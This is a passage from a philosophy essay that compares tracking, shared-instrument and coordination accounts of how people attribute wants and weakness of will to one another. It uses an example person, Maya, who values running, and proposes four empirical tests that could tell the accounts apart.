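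This view allows for weakness of will, which most models of inverse planning don't. McGeer suggests that a person's values are desires she thinks she ought to have and tries to regulate herself by, even if other desires are often stronger. Maya can therefore value running even though she usually stays in bed. She sets the alarm, counts each lie-in as a lapse and tries to do better, and on McGeer's account, doing this is what it means to value running. When she says at breakfast that she should have gone, she is making up her mind about running and letting others hold her to it, more than reporting a value she has found by introspection. McGeer thinks people have authority about their own minds because they shape them in this way. In an earlier paper, McGeer (2007) argues that we owe people deference about themselves insofar as we treat them as rational, responsible agents.

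The standards people hold each other to could still be conventions. In his 1969 book *Convention*, Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that people follow in a recurring situation because each expects the others to follow it and prefers to follow it if they do. There must also be another regularity that could have served instead. Suppose that when Maya says in the evening that she wants to run, she may mean either "get me up whatever I say in the morning" or "I'll go if I feel like it". Her sister must decide whether to knock on her door. The invented numbers show how well each combination works for both of them.

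| | Sister knocks | Sister lets her sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Maya means "get me up" | 1 | 0 |
| Maya means "if I feel like it" | 0 | 1 |

Two solutions are stable, because once their habits match, neither gains by changing alone. One family may settle on knocking and another on leaving people to sleep. Within each family, everyone understands everyone else. But when Maya stays in bed, observers from the first family will call her weak-willed, while observers from the second will see nothing wrong. Lewis includes a similar convention, of truthfulness, among his six constraints on interpreting Karl. This convention helps determine what Karl's words mean, but it doesn't by itself give anyone new wants.

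Mindshaping is supposed to change what people want as well. Matteo Mameli introduced the term in 2001 for cases where attributing a mental state to someone creates expectations that help bring that state about. *Mindshaping* (Huebner, 2013), a review of Zawidzki's book of the same name, describes one of Mameli's examples. Adults expect girls to have certain feelings, so they keep them away from toys designed for boys. The girls then have different experiences, come to see themselves differently, and behave in ways that confirm what the adults expected.

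So a convention can make its own attributions true, but only for some people and only after a time. Suppose everyone in a town thinks the 100 local children want to run at six in the morning, and 30 of them do. As they grow up, another 40 come to value running and hold themselves to it. The remaining 30 learn to set alarms and look sorry when they miss a run, but never care about running. The townspeople have agreed about all 100 from the start, but they were right about only 30 at first and are right about 70 now. Nobody can tell who the last 30 are, because they behave just like people who value running but are weak-willed.

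Some criticisms of Zawidzki suggest that this last group might be large. Huebner thinks that much of what looks like mindshaping could work through simple rewards and punishments, which also shape behavior in other animals. Jacob doubts that anything could shape people's minds, rather than just their behavior, without already relying on mindreading. Parents who scold a child for laziness have already judged that she is lazy rather than ill, and Zawidzki's account has to explain how they tell the difference.

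People also dispute the terms in which others describe them. The program of ESPP's *Symposium mindshaping* (2026) describes the neurodiversity movement, which campaigns for the acceptance of autism and other differences, as contesting the norms in the concepts people use to understand each other and themselves. McGeer accepts that the norms can be unjust, and mentions norms about gender and race. If living up to an attribution were enough to make it true, someone who had spent years acting as others expected could never discover that they had been wrong about her. But people do sometimes report discovering this, and it would be odd to tell them that they can't have.

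### Four tests

All three accounts can explain why people who know Maya agree about her. They lead to different expectations in four less ordinary cases.

| Case | Tracking | Shared instrument | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers of a very different kind | They come to attribute the same wants and errors | They predict the same behavior but divide it differently | They misread people until they learn the local norms |
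| Unfamiliar situations | Observers' mistakes are mostly independent, and more evidence brings them together | Observers still agree, and go wrong together | Agreement breaks down until people settle on new norms |
| Evidence from inside the brain | It can help to show which reading is correct | It shows similar machinery in observers, but someone still has to interpret what it shows in Maya | People who fit the same description may differ inside |
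| Telling someone about a rival reading | She keeps whichever reading fits her | The usual reading keeps its hold | She may adopt the new reading and change to fit it |

Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics without thinking of people as having beliefs or wants. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he says they would be missing "something perfectly objective". Armstrong would expect the Martians to be free to interpret people in some other way. Testing this would require observers who share neither human ancestry nor a human upbringing. Language models don't qualify, because they learned to interpret people from what people wrote. When GPT-4o attributes the same wants as human observers do, this shows that a way of interpreting people can be passed on, not that GPT-4o discovered the wants independently. A machine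 that had never encountered human talk about minds would be a better test, but its designers would have to avoid teaching it their own assumptions when they asked it what people want.

Disagreement from such an observer would be stronger evidence against Lewis's view than against Dennett's, because Dennett accepts that creatures with other senses or interests might notice different patterns that are just as real. McGeer takes the mutual misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people as evidence for coordination. She thinks this misunderstanding is hard to explain if theory of mind is a general ability to detect mental states. But two groups with somewhat different inherited interpreters would also misread each other, so it fits the shared-instrument account too.

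In unfamiliar situations, the useful evidence is whether observers tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose Maya and many people like her are each offered a pill that would remove their wish to run, and observers predict who will take it, each with 70% accuracy. If two observers agree only because both partly detect the truth, their mistakes should be independent. They will both be right in $0.7^2 = 0.49$ of the cases and both wrong in $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so they will agree 58% of the time. If they apply the same method to the same evidence, they will always agree, and both will be wrong in 30% of the cases. Agreement well above 58% would suggest a shared bias, like the one Nisbett and Bellows found when outsiders' guesses matched readers' mistaken reports about themselves.

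Two good observers can also both be wrong if the evidence misleads them, so researchers would have to show them different samples of each person's behavior. The coordination account gives another reason to compare communities. If that account is right, people who had never heard of such a pill should disagree about who would take it, and should begin to agree within each community once taking it had become respectable or shameful there.

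The significance of brain evidence depends on the kind of tracking. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs and wants are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought", and that errors are noise on top of them. If he was right, a good enough scanner might show that Maya's want to run was still intact on a tired morning and that something else was interfering. Dennett thinks an orderly pattern can come from a disorderly process. He made a second set of bar pictures by starting with blurred bands and repeatedly recoloring the dots by a vote within small groups of neighbors, which gradually produced fairly sharp edges. Nothing in that process contained a clean pattern of bars. So if a scanner found no tidy want in Maya's brain, this would count against Fodor's view but not Dennett's.

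Suppose the scanner finds one signal in Maya's brain that follows the plan she made last night and another that follows the warmth of the bed. The scanner can't show which is what she really wants and which is interference. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can interpret it faithfully as having that pattern. This might eliminate many contrived readings of Maya's brain, but a reading that reversed all the signs would need only a slightly longer program. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had posed his problem too individualistically, because Karl is not the only being of his kind. Researchers could similarly look at people whose wants nobody disputes and see which signal corresponds to those wants, but they would still be relying on the common reading of those people. On the coordination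 account, the signals might also vary a good deal between people whom everyone describes as weak-willed. Quine compared speakers of one language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside.

The last test would be the easiest to run. Researchers could recruit people like Maya, tell a randomly chosen half that they are weak-willed and the other half that they are choosy and have nothing to apologize for, and follow both groups for a year. Their behavior over those months would be better evidence than an immediate "yes, that's me", since people in the choice-blindness experiments defended opinions that were the reverse of what they had said. If both groups went back to calling their lie-ins failures, the common reading would look like a visual illusion that persists after someone has explained it, as the shared-instrument account suggests. Suppose instead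 that the people who heard they were choosy gave up their alarms and felt content, while the other group went on setting alarms and feeling guilty. Random assignment makes it likely that both groups began with about the same mix of people, so much of the difference would have to come from what the researchers had told them, even if a defender of tracking said that the contented people had been choosy all along.
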